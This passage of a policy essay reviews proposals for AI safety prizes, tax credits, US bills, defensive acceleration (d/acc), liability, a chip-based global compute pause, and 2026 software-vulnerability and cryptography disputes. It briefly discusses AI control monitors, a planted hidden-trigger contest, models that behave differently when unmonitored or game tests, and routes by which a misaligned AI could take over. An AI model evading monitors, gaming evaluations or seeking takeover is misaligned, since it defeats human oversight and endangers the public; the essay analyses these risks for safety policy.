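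The proposal also aims to give European companies a competitive advantage, and it suggests that the EU might admit only EU-based institutions. This aim conflicts with open release, because a method that American and Chinese labs can copy gives a European company at most a short lead. The EU could compromise by requiring winners to publish the safety method and the test results but not the model itself. Safety knowledge would still spread, and the winner would keep a product to sell.

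### Hardware and other results that are easy to check

Delaney thinks the most promising subject for a prize is verification hardware, which would let outsiders check what the chips in a data centre are doing. One idea, which he takes from the AI Futures Project, is to retrofit data centres so they can run existing models but not train new ones. A sponsor could reward a working prototype or make an advance market commitment to buy a set number of devices.

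A sponsor could specify such a device in detail. It might have to block training, slow the running of models by less than 5%, cost less than $1,000 per chip and withstand six months of attacks by paid specialists. The attacks are essential because a government that wanted to cheat would try much harder to defeat the device than a team giving a demonstration would. An advance market commitment would get the devices built, but they would be useless until labs agreed to install them, and somebody would still have to negotiate that agreement.

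Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high confidence that alignment is solved. But he expects many small advances along the way, so he would not put all the money into one final payment.

Delaney thinks prizes would suit some narrower problems better. In AI control, which aims to contain a model that may be misaligned, entrants could use a weak model to build a supervisor for a stronger one. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's malicious actions within a limit on computing power. In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger in a model. The trigger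 had been deliberately planted, so the organisers knew the answer. Delaney warns that interpretability research changes quickly, so a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year.

A reader pointed out to Delaney that paying later saves a sponsor money only if the sponsor's funds grow faster than the entrants'. Governments rarely meet that condition, because they can usually borrow more cheaply than the entrants. Suppose a team wants a return of 20% a year and the government borrows at 4%. To match $10 million today, the government would have to offer the team $17.3 million in three years, which at 4% is worth about $15.4 million today. A government should therefore delay payment to avoid paying for failures, not to pay less for successes.

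### Rewards for careful companies

Prizes for findings leave companies free to ignore what the winners discover. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewarding companies for their own conduct instead. Arbel argues that rivalry with China and industry lobbying have made mandatory rules hard to pass in the United States, while rewards impose no costs on developers and can appeal to politicians who oppose regulation.

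| Reward | What the company would do | Arbel's precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Spend money on safety research | Credits for developing drugs for rare diseases |
| Tax credit for its customers | Sell a model with a safety certificate | Credits for buying energy-efficient appliances |
| Priority for government contracts | Show leadership in safety | Federal spending on COVID-19 vaccines |
| Presidential medal | Make a safety breakthrough and publish some of its methods or tools | The Baldrige award for quality in business |

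If a customer credit gave American businesses 10% back on certified models, foreign developers that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to seek the certificate too. Arbel also suggests letting safety inventors patent their methods but requiring them to license these to anyone at a modest price. This would solve the problem in the ZEW proposal differently, since rivals could use the method while the inventor still earned money from it.

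The precedents vary in strength. After Congress created the credit for rare-disease drugs in 1983, hundreds of such drugs won approval, but it is unclear how many of them resulted from the credit. Arbel cites an estimate that the Baldrige award, which carries no cash, produced benefits 820 times its cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned that estimate. He also cites a federal programme that lets workplaces with good safety practices fly a special flag. Their injury rates are about half their industry's average, but workplaces that are already safe are more likely to qualify.

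A government that pays for conduct must check it continuously. Arbel recalls that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A government that had paid for that promise would have received very little. It would also have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the conduct to continue, whereas it would pay only once for a published finding.

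Another problem with a tax credit is that companies decide how to label their research. With a 20% credit, a lab that relabelled $500 million of ordinary reliability work as safety research would collect $100 million without changing what it does. Arbel replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to improve capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make no sense. That may be true of diverting money, but relabelling existing work is easy and profitable. The credit for rare-disease drugs avoids much of this problem because counting patients is easier than deciding whether a research project is about safety. Arbel's companion proposal with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal includes audits to guard against relabelling.

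### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have introduced several bills that would create prizes for AI. Most would reward uses of AI or advances in its capability, with safety as one topic among many.

| Bill | Who would run the prizes | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026 | National Science Foundation | Part of one of 16 categories |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | White House science office | Several of many possible priorities |
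| Homeland Security prize bill (December 2025) | Department of Homeland Security | The main subject |
| H.R. 9506 (June 2026) | White House science office | The title mentions only AI in general |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | White House science office | Interpretability is one of several topics |

The US Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would give each winner at least $1 million and allow prizes above $50 million. For each challenge, the National Science Foundation would have to publish a precise problem, measures of success and a way to check results. Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor, links the bill to both competitiveness and safety. In *Booker, Rounds, Heinrich, Lieu, and Obernolte Reintroduce Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act*, a statement from Sen. Booker's office, he said that leading in AI would let the country make sure "strong safeguards are built in".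 But the only compulsory challenge concerns cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner, so the programme could run for years without offering a safety prize.

The bill provides no money for the prizes, but the foundation could ask other agencies, companies and charities to contribute. It could not consider their contributions when choosing the winners, but the bill has no such rule for choosing the challenges. A lab could therefore offer to pay for a contest on a problem it wanted solved for commercial reasons. Winners would have to be American companies, citizens or permanent residents. This would keep the money in the country but exclude foreign researchers whose safety work could protect Americans just as well.

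The Future of AI Innovation Act, now before the US Congress, would allow but not require the White House to create a prize programme. Possible topics include controlling AI systems and preventing their misuse, although one of the programme's two stated purposes is to speed up US AI development. Another bill, the closest to a pure safety prize, would have the Department of Homeland Security run contests on interpretability and on making AI products resist attacks. The Senate sent that bill to a committee the day it was introduced, according to The Lobby News (2025).

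Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The AI Grand Challenges Act first appeared in 2024 and failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop. PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists the new House version as still in committee. The Future of AI Innovation Act is also in committee, according to Modern Action's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, and so is H.R. 9506, according to LegiScan (2026).

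Other AI bills have moved further. The House Science Committee approved a group of them in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) lists no prize bill among them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

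The Great American AI Act would combine prizes with rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed auditors and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The prizes could pay for research that makes the audits more reliable, and the audits could show whether companies used that research.

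### Can judges recognise success?

The Australian prize has the hardest goal to specify. A mathematical proof remains valid once experts have checked it, but an AI system that behaves well in every test may behave differently when it has more power or detects that it is not being monitored. Waiting for several months of trouble-free use would reveal some faults, but not this change in behaviour. The board could pay for a method that withstands many attempts to break it, but such a method would fall short of solving alignment.

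The ZEW milestones are easier to judge because they concern behaviour that testers can observe, but they are also easier to game. The authors point out that if the test counts forbidden words, a developer can remove those words and leave the dangerous content. They propose using many independent testers with different methods, which makes it harder to prepare a model for one particular test. A developer could still find unexpected ways to satisfy the testers.

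Finding independent judges may be as difficult as writing the rules. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for companies that might enter, and the AI Grand Challenges Act would allow judges from the private sector. A government that offered a $50 million prize would also have to pay for competent judges. The government has some expertise in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Roll Call reports that Congress gave the center at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill to establish the center in law would allow $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he later withdrew.

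A reader of Delaney's article proposed judging the same work many times. For each of ten years, ten juries would decide who had done most to make things go well that year. The first jury would decide one year later and the last ten years later, and each would award $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. A safety method that looked unimportant at first could still win once its value became clear. The sponsor would not have to define a technical goal in advance, but researchers would have to guess what future juries would admire.

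### Would the work happen anyway?

Factual accuracy, ZEW's example of a safety measure, would probably improve without a prize, so a lab could collect several payments for progress it had already planned. The EU could reduce this problem by forecasting each year's improvement and setting the milestone well beyond the forecast. It would do better to choose properties that customers hardly notice, such as resistance to attempts to extract help with a biological weapon.

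A tax credit would also pay for much existing work unless it covered only increases in spending. Public funding for verification hardware is more likely to pay for new work, because the market is unlikely to fund the invention. A lab has little reason to buy a device that limits its own training when its rivals have not installed one.

The Australian prize would hardly affect whether frontier labs look for a solution to alignment, because a lab that found one would gain far more from using it than from the prize. The prize might still lead the winner to publish the solution, which would benefit everyone. Whether $100 million is enough depends on how much of its lead the lab would lose by publishing.

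### Is the money enough to move a frontier lab?

Gan's race model can give a rough estimate of what a month's lead is worth to a lab. The estimate assumes three evenly matched labs and sets κ, which measures how much speed affects who wins, at 0.075. A month's lead then raises a lab's chance of winning by about 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. If the commercial reward for winning is $100 billion, that lead is worth about $1.7 billion, or $56 million a day.

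A lab certain to win a $100 million safety prize would therefore accept a delay of about two days to get it. The table shows how this delay changes with the sizes of the prize and the commercial reward.

| Safety prize | Reward of $10 billion | Reward of $100 billion | Reward of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 hours | 26 minutes | 3 minutes |
| $50 million | 9 days | 22 hours | 2 hours |
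| $100 million | 18 days | 43 hours | 4 hours |
| $1 billion | 6 months | 18 days | 43 hours |

A lab with only a 50% chance of winning the prize would accept half as much delay. The $100 billion is an assumption, and OpenAI's reported valuation suggests investors expect much more. If publishing an alignment solution would shorten the winner's lead by more than about two days, the Australian prize would not be enough to make it share.

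The same arithmetic applies to fines. The draft Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day. In this example, a lab that gained a day's lead by breaking the rules would still be $55 million better off after paying. The draft also lets attorneys general ask a court to stop the violation, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

But a lab could do some safety work without delaying a model, by giving the problem to a few researchers. If it had an even chance of winning $100 million, it could spend up to $50 million on the attempt, enough for 25 researchers at $2 million each for a year. Arbel makes a similar point about tax credits, which only have to influence the next decision about staff or chips. Suppose a lab is choosing between a capability project it values at $20 million and a safety project it values at $18 million, and each costs $15 million. A 20% credit on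 the safety project would be worth $3 million, enough to make the lab choose it. If the capability project were worth $30 million, the credit wouldn't change the lab's choice.

A government that wanted to buy delay could do so much more cheaply by paying all three labs on condition that they all slowed down. Each lab would then need compensation only for delayed profits, which would amount to 0.25% of its expected value in Gan's scenario. If the $100 billion is half of the industry's eventual value, the government would pay about $170 million per lab, or $500 million in total, compared with about $1.8 billion to get a single lab to slow down alone.

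The cheaper deal works only if rivals can detect cheating quickly. If they needed three days to notice that a lab had secretly carried on, the lead it gained would be worth another $170 million, and the government would have to pay each lab about twice as much. Verification hardware could speed up detection. An ordinary prize for a finding cannot achieve a joint slowdown, because it pays one winner and places no condition on the others.

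### What a prize can do for outsiders

A university group can care a great deal about a prize that means little to a frontier lab. Suppose ten researchers would spend $4 million over two years for a 5% chance of winning $100 million. Their expected winnings are $5 million, so the attempt is worthwhile if they can raise the $4 million. Unlike a frontier lab, they also wouldn't risk falling behind competitors while they work on it. Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside the frontier companies, since cash motivates them more.

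Delaney thinks a prize with a famous name could attract far more effort than its money alone would justify. Arbel expects a medal to influence even frontier labs, because their researchers care about status and the labs compete to hire them. He adds that companies cannot reliably fake prestige, though that depends on whether the judges can distinguish real safety work from a more capable model.

Outsiders often lack the computing power to test their ideas on large models. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving researchers and students access to computing power and data. A prize sponsor could also provide chips to promising teams, which would combine push and pull funding.

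A safety method developed outside the labs protects the public only if labs adopt it. A sponsor with $100 million could pay $70 million when independent testers confirm that a method works and the other $30 million once two frontier labs are using it. This would give the winner a reason to make the method cheap and easy to install. Holding back much more would be unfair to the winner, since a lab might reject a good method because it would delay the next release.

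## Defensive acceleration (d/acc) as a policy

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal about which technologies a society should speed up. It is broader than a safety prize, which pays for one result at a time. Vitalik Buterin introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and added policies for advanced AI in *d/acc* (2025). When he wrote the first essay, the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, was winning support for faster technological progress in general. Buterin agrees that delay does harm, but he thinks people should choose what to accelerate. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

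### Why easier defence could allow more freedom

When attacks are easy, people want a powerful authority to catch attackers before they act, and that authority may abuse its power. Defenses that stop most attacks reduce the need for this kind of control. Secure software, for example, reduces the pressure to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quickly available vaccines reduce the pressure to restrict people who might spread a disease.

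Buterin's main example is Switzerland, whose cantons hold much of the power and whose voters decide major questions by referendum. He attributes the system's survival partly to mountains that make the country hard to invade. A few chosen examples can't establish a general rule. Easy defence can also protect rulers from their subjects, as castles protected medieval lords. Buterin acknowledges this risk in the second essay, where he asks for the Swiss kind of defence rather than the feudal kind. He therefore favours defences that people can inspect or run themselves.

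Buterin also doubts that decentralised groups are good at punishing harm. Gitcoin funds open-source projects by letting people direct money to work they value. When Buterin proposed also letting them pay to reduce the funding of projects they considered harmful, many people hated the idea. If a defence makes harm unlikely, a group doesn't have to agree on whom to punish.

Buterin applies the idea to four fields.

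| Field | Threat | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | War and broken supply chains | Starlink satellites, which helped keep Ukraine online |
| Biology | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters and open-source vaccines |
| Computer security | Attackers whom everyone would recognise as attackers | Web browsers that stop a site from reading the other files on a computer |
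| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which adds context to a social media post if users across the political spectrum approve of it |

The second essay describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042 that ends without compulsory measures. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and air filters in most buildings prevent 40% of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If 60% of people also wear masks or stay at home when a cheap test detects the virus, and this prevents two-thirds of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 0.9. The outbreak then dies out, which neither measure would achieve by itself.

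### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to work everywhere, but that they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. In his view, they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

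The principle may be much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching cities to defend themselves.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues identify two conditions for using the principle: someone must recognise a technology's effects early enough, and someone must be able to change when it arrives. They found that both are sometimes possible. The first can be hard to meet. For example, in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other dangers, while Buterin considers it the greatest danger.

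Bostrom and Buterin also disagree about how far to trust individual countries. Bostrom thought a technology that helps attack and defence equally could still be worth developing if a responsible country did it first. Buterin objects to relying on any one country to stay responsible, and wants limits on AI to apply to everyone equally.

### How d/acc connects speed and safety

Buterin thinks the AI safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, which few of them want to hear. He would tell them to "build profitable things" but to be selective about which ones. A company that sells air filters or secure software doesn't have to choose between growing quickly and protecting people.

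Under d/acc, speed and safety are complements if better AI produces better defences and those defences make it safe to use more AI. Suppose a bank won't let AI agents handle its accounts because hackers could take control of the agents. An AI system that found and fixed the bank's security flaws would remove that obstacle and make the agents more valuable. Buterin adds that many defensive tools have other uses. Cheap medical scanners could help with both pandemics and cancer, and privacy tools could make people more willing to share data with researchers.

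This argument is weaker for a frontier lab. Better defences elsewhere don't change what the lab gains by beating its rivals, and they could lead it to take more risks, as safety research does in Gan's race model. But unlike most safety measures, defences such as air filters can be installed without delaying a model.

Defences could reduce the damage from the AI incidents that Jackson expects, without slowing down a country's companies. Open-source defences would also help rival countries. That is a drawback for a government that wants an advantage, but a vaccine that stops an outbreak abroad also protects people at home.

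### Liability

In the second essay, Buterin responds to critics who said that advanced AI might arrive too soon for defences alone to be enough. He is wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. For example, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from such rules, and he considers armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophe.

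He therefore prefers liability, which makes people pay for harm whatever technology caused it, although he admits that it wouldn't restrain armed forces either.

| Who would pay | What they would have reason to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose AI that does what they ask | Some are anonymous or could not pay |
| Deployers, which offer AI as a service | Restrict dangerous uses | The rule misses people who run open models themselves |
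| Developers | Build safer models | Others can alter an open model after its release |
| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | Secure their computers and laboratories | Some lack the money or staff |

Buterin would first hold users liable, because they decide what the AI does. Most of a developer's customers could pay for ordinary harm, so the developer would have a reason to sell products that don't get them sued. For larger harms, he would also hold deployers and developers liable, since they have more money and more influence over the model.

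His most unusual suggestion is to make equipment owners liable. A company that had to pay when an AI used its servers to harm other people would have more reason to secure them. But a small hospital might be unable to afford better security or the damages, so it would need help as well as the threat of liability.

### A worldwide pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would work as follows:

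1. Manufacturers add a secure module to every industrial AI chip, but not to consumer devices.
2. The chip keeps running only if the module receives signatures from three international bodies each week. At least one of them must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every chip, so nobody can authorise one user without authorising all the others.
4. If any of the three bodies withholds its signature, all the chips stop.

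The third step is meant to prevent exemptions for armed forces or favoured companies, but it would also take AI away from defenders, including hospitals and the engineers who use it to repair software. Each of the three bodies would gain the power to shut down most of the world's AI, which conflicts with d/acc's aim of spreading power.

Governments would have to prepare years in advance, because existing chips lack the module. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the module, 12.5% of computing power would still lack it after three years, so a 90% cut would not yet be possible. A 99% cut would become possible after almost seven years.

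Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary measures. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. The extra time these measures provide is useful only if people use it to build defences.

### Paying for public goods

Many defences are public goods, so the people who build them can't easily charge everyone who benefits. Buterin wants to fund such work without letting a small group of officials decide which projects get the money.

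One method is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds more to projects that many people support. The project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the sum is 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. (If the sponsor's budget is too small, it scales all the payments down.)

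Buterin acknowledges that funding by donation can turn into a popularity contest. Apps that people see every day attract donations, while the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. Awards by expert judges reduce this problem but favor people who know the judges personally.

Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors would make comparisons instead of overall judgements, such as how much two pieces of software each contributed to a third. Suppose a vaccine project earns $1 million, and jurors credit 20% of its success to a software library and 25% of the library's success to a small tool. The tool's developers would receive $50,000, even if no juror thought of them when judging the vaccine. There are far too many such links for people to assess, so competing AI models would estimate them all and jurors would check a random sample. Payments would be based on the combination of models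 that best matched the jurors' answers.

### When a tool can attack and defend

An AI system that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, unlike an air filter, which is no use to an attacker. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Big Think that he doesn't find the idea of defensive technology coherent, and asked, "Defensive of who, from what?" According to the same article, governments and companies can present surveillance, censorship or a monopoly as defence.

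Buterin replies that people also disagree about what counts as freedom, and that unclear cases don't make an idea useless. This is a fair reply when the choice is between vaccines and biological weapons, but it is less helpful for general-purpose AI, where the same advance may improve both attack and defence. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), faster AI research could produce new attack capabilities before the defences against them, although it could also speed up the defences.

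Contests between AI systems don't show a clear advantage for attackers. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which AI defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws and AI attackers gained entry through 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the system running and stopped every intrusion.

Even when a tool can't be made to favour defenders, its developer can favour them by controlling who has access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) considers policies ranging from promoting access for defenders to denying it by default. Anthropic has tried something similar with Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Such a policy can give defenders a head start, but it also lets one company decide who counts as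 a defender, so the defensive and decentralised parts of d/acc conflict.

### Getting defences into use

Defensive technology protects people only once it is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors need to know an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and that there are no standard ways to check this. Attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails.

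The problem is worst for organisations with old systems and little money. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) warns that they will face stronger attackers without being able to adopt AI defences, and applies the same reasoning to poorer countries. Buterin would respond with liability and public funding. Besides research, a d/acc budget would have to pay for installation and maintenance, which are less likely to interest the inventors he hopes to attract.

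### Whether a culture of defence can last

Buterin writes that profit-seeking will not automatically lead to the right technologies. He hopes engineers will choose defensive work and that their peers will respect them for it. But an engineer who refuses to build a weapon may lose the contract to someone else, and the next generation of engineers may have other values.

He gives solar power as an example of how culture can change incentives. Concern about the climate led engineers to work on solar panels and led governments and companies to fund them, which helped make them cheap. Once a product is cheap, people will buy it whether or not they share its inventors' values. The same could happen with air filters, because customers also want cleaner air. It is less likely with protection against a rare catastrophe, which may need liability or public money indefinitely.

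### Whether defences would stop a misaligned AI

Buterin argues that an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. D/acc would strengthen the defences against each of these, and even an AI that nobody controls would have to overcome those defences.

But an AI could try attacks in several fields, while most human attackers know only one. Suppose the defences in each of the three fields stop 90% of attempts, and the outcomes are independent. A human attacker who knows one field succeeds 10% of the time, while an AI that tries all three succeeds 27% of the time. If the defences in one field stop only half of attempts, the AI succeeds about 60% of the time, so strong defences in two fields can't make up for a weak one. Strong defences also do little against an AI that its owners have already trusted with access.

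Another difficulty is that societies usually improve their defences after something has gone wrong. The successes Buterin cites, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, came after years of visible damage, but with a superintelligent AI there might be no chance to try again.

Time may also be short. The critics Buterin found most convincing expected AGI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. He accepted that building defences might not be enough if they were right, so he proposed liability and the pause. In the longer term, he hopes people will merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which would take far longer than those critics' timeline allows.

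These objections are strongest when the AI is much more capable than people. Current AI agents still depend on ordinary security flaws, and better isolation could have limited OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

AI has advanced defensive work most visibly in software security. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the rise to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

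If attackers exploited 1.4% of registered flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws still rose from about 670 to 1,400 because the total grew. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) similarly reports Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The website Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total, which has grown partly because more organisations gained the right to register flaws. If many of the additional flaws are minor, the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit may have risen.

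Some of this is good news for defenders, because a flaw they find first can be repaired. In July, a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them carry out attacks (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws therefore had a recorded fix. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that since September the company had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 more fixes.

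The ledger probably understates the repairs. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws, which is still only about one in eight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) had already reported the same total for 2 November, so the higher number of repairs may come from a different way of counting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

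The total of 37,966 findings is a poor measure of the backlog because nobody has checked most of them. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports without this review to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

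Whether security flaws get fixed seems to depend partly on who owns the software. Anthropic says its staff fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it both pays for the repairs and benefits from them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and their work mostly benefits other people. Anthropic's count isn't directly comparable with the open-source figures, since an internal "issue" may be trivial, but the difference is what one would expect when repairs are a public good.

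### Why more discoveries can fail to help

Suppose a team of maintainers can repair 50 flaws a month. If AI raises reports from 40 to 100 a month, the team makes only 10 more repairs a month, and its backlog grows by 50 every month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue of this kind, in which an overloaded team also becomes worse at deciding what to repair first. It concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough.

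The bottleneck in defence can be either finding flaws or repairing them. In one version of the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders keep attacks under control only if discovery and repair are both faster than the growth in attacks. For example, if attacks grow at a rate of 4, defenders who find flaws at a rate of 5 and repair them at a rate of 6 keep up. If AI doubles the growth in attacks to 8 and the speed of repair to 12, but discovery stays at 5, they fall behind. Money for defence should therefore go to whichever step is slower, which appears to be repair for open-source software in 2026.

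Repairing the 4,866 reported flaws might not cost much. If each took eight hours to check and repair, the work would take about 39,000 hours, or $3.9 million at $100 an hour. A government could pay for each accepted repair, much as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded fixes as well as discoveries. But finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, since someone unfamiliar with a program can easily break it while trying to repair it.

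Better priorities would help too. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing which flaws to fix by whether attackers are exploiting them, how exposed the system is and what damage an attack would do. If defenders could identify the 1.4% in advance, they would have about 1,400 urgent flaws instead of 100,000. But figures from the security firm Rapid7, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, suggest that defenders who wait for evidence of attacks will often be too late.

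Users also have to install each repair. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. The attacks began within 24 hours of the flaws they exploited receiving public identification numbers. A small clinic is unlikely to update its software that quickly.

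AI companies are now shortening the time they give software projects to fix flaws before publishing them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with AI would soon find the same flaw. But a project that receives 40 serious reports and can fix 15 a month would finish within 90 days and still have 25 left after 30. Anthropic would then publish those 25 flaws unfixed unless it gave the project more time.

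### The PHP emergency

A more encouraging case involves PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

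This is roughly how d/acc is supposed to work. Commercial AI models helped defenders find the flaws, and the developers had fixes ready within days of the emergency becoming public. It probably helped that many large organisations depend on PHP and were willing to disrupt their own services. An obscure program with the same flaws would have received much less attention. Five days without mass attacks is also a short test, because some websites take months to install an update.

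### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

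On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

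Her argument is strong because replacing a cryptographic method can take years. Suppose banks and governments need four years to replace one, and a foreign lab will discover its weakness in three. If an American lab finds the weakness now and quietly tells the people who can replace the method, the banks and governments are exposed for one year. If the American labs pause and nobody starts the replacement until the foreign lab's discovery becomes known, they are exposed for at least four. Cryptographers also need research to test whether the new method is better than the old one.

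The case for a pause depends on whether the American lab's discovery can be kept secret. If it leaked immediately, attackers could use it for the whole four years, starting three years earlier than they otherwise could. A pause could be better if such a leak were likely and foreign labs were far behind. The NSA may know more than the public about the risk of a leak and the progress of foreign labs, but it also collects foreign intelligence, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret for its own use.

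Continuing the research while restricting its details is a reasonable compromise if the people who must replace the weak methods learn enough to begin. An open-source maintainer can repair a program alone, but a new cryptographic standard requires many companies and governments to change their systems together. Secrecy makes that harder to organise, so the restrictions should loosen as replacements become ready.
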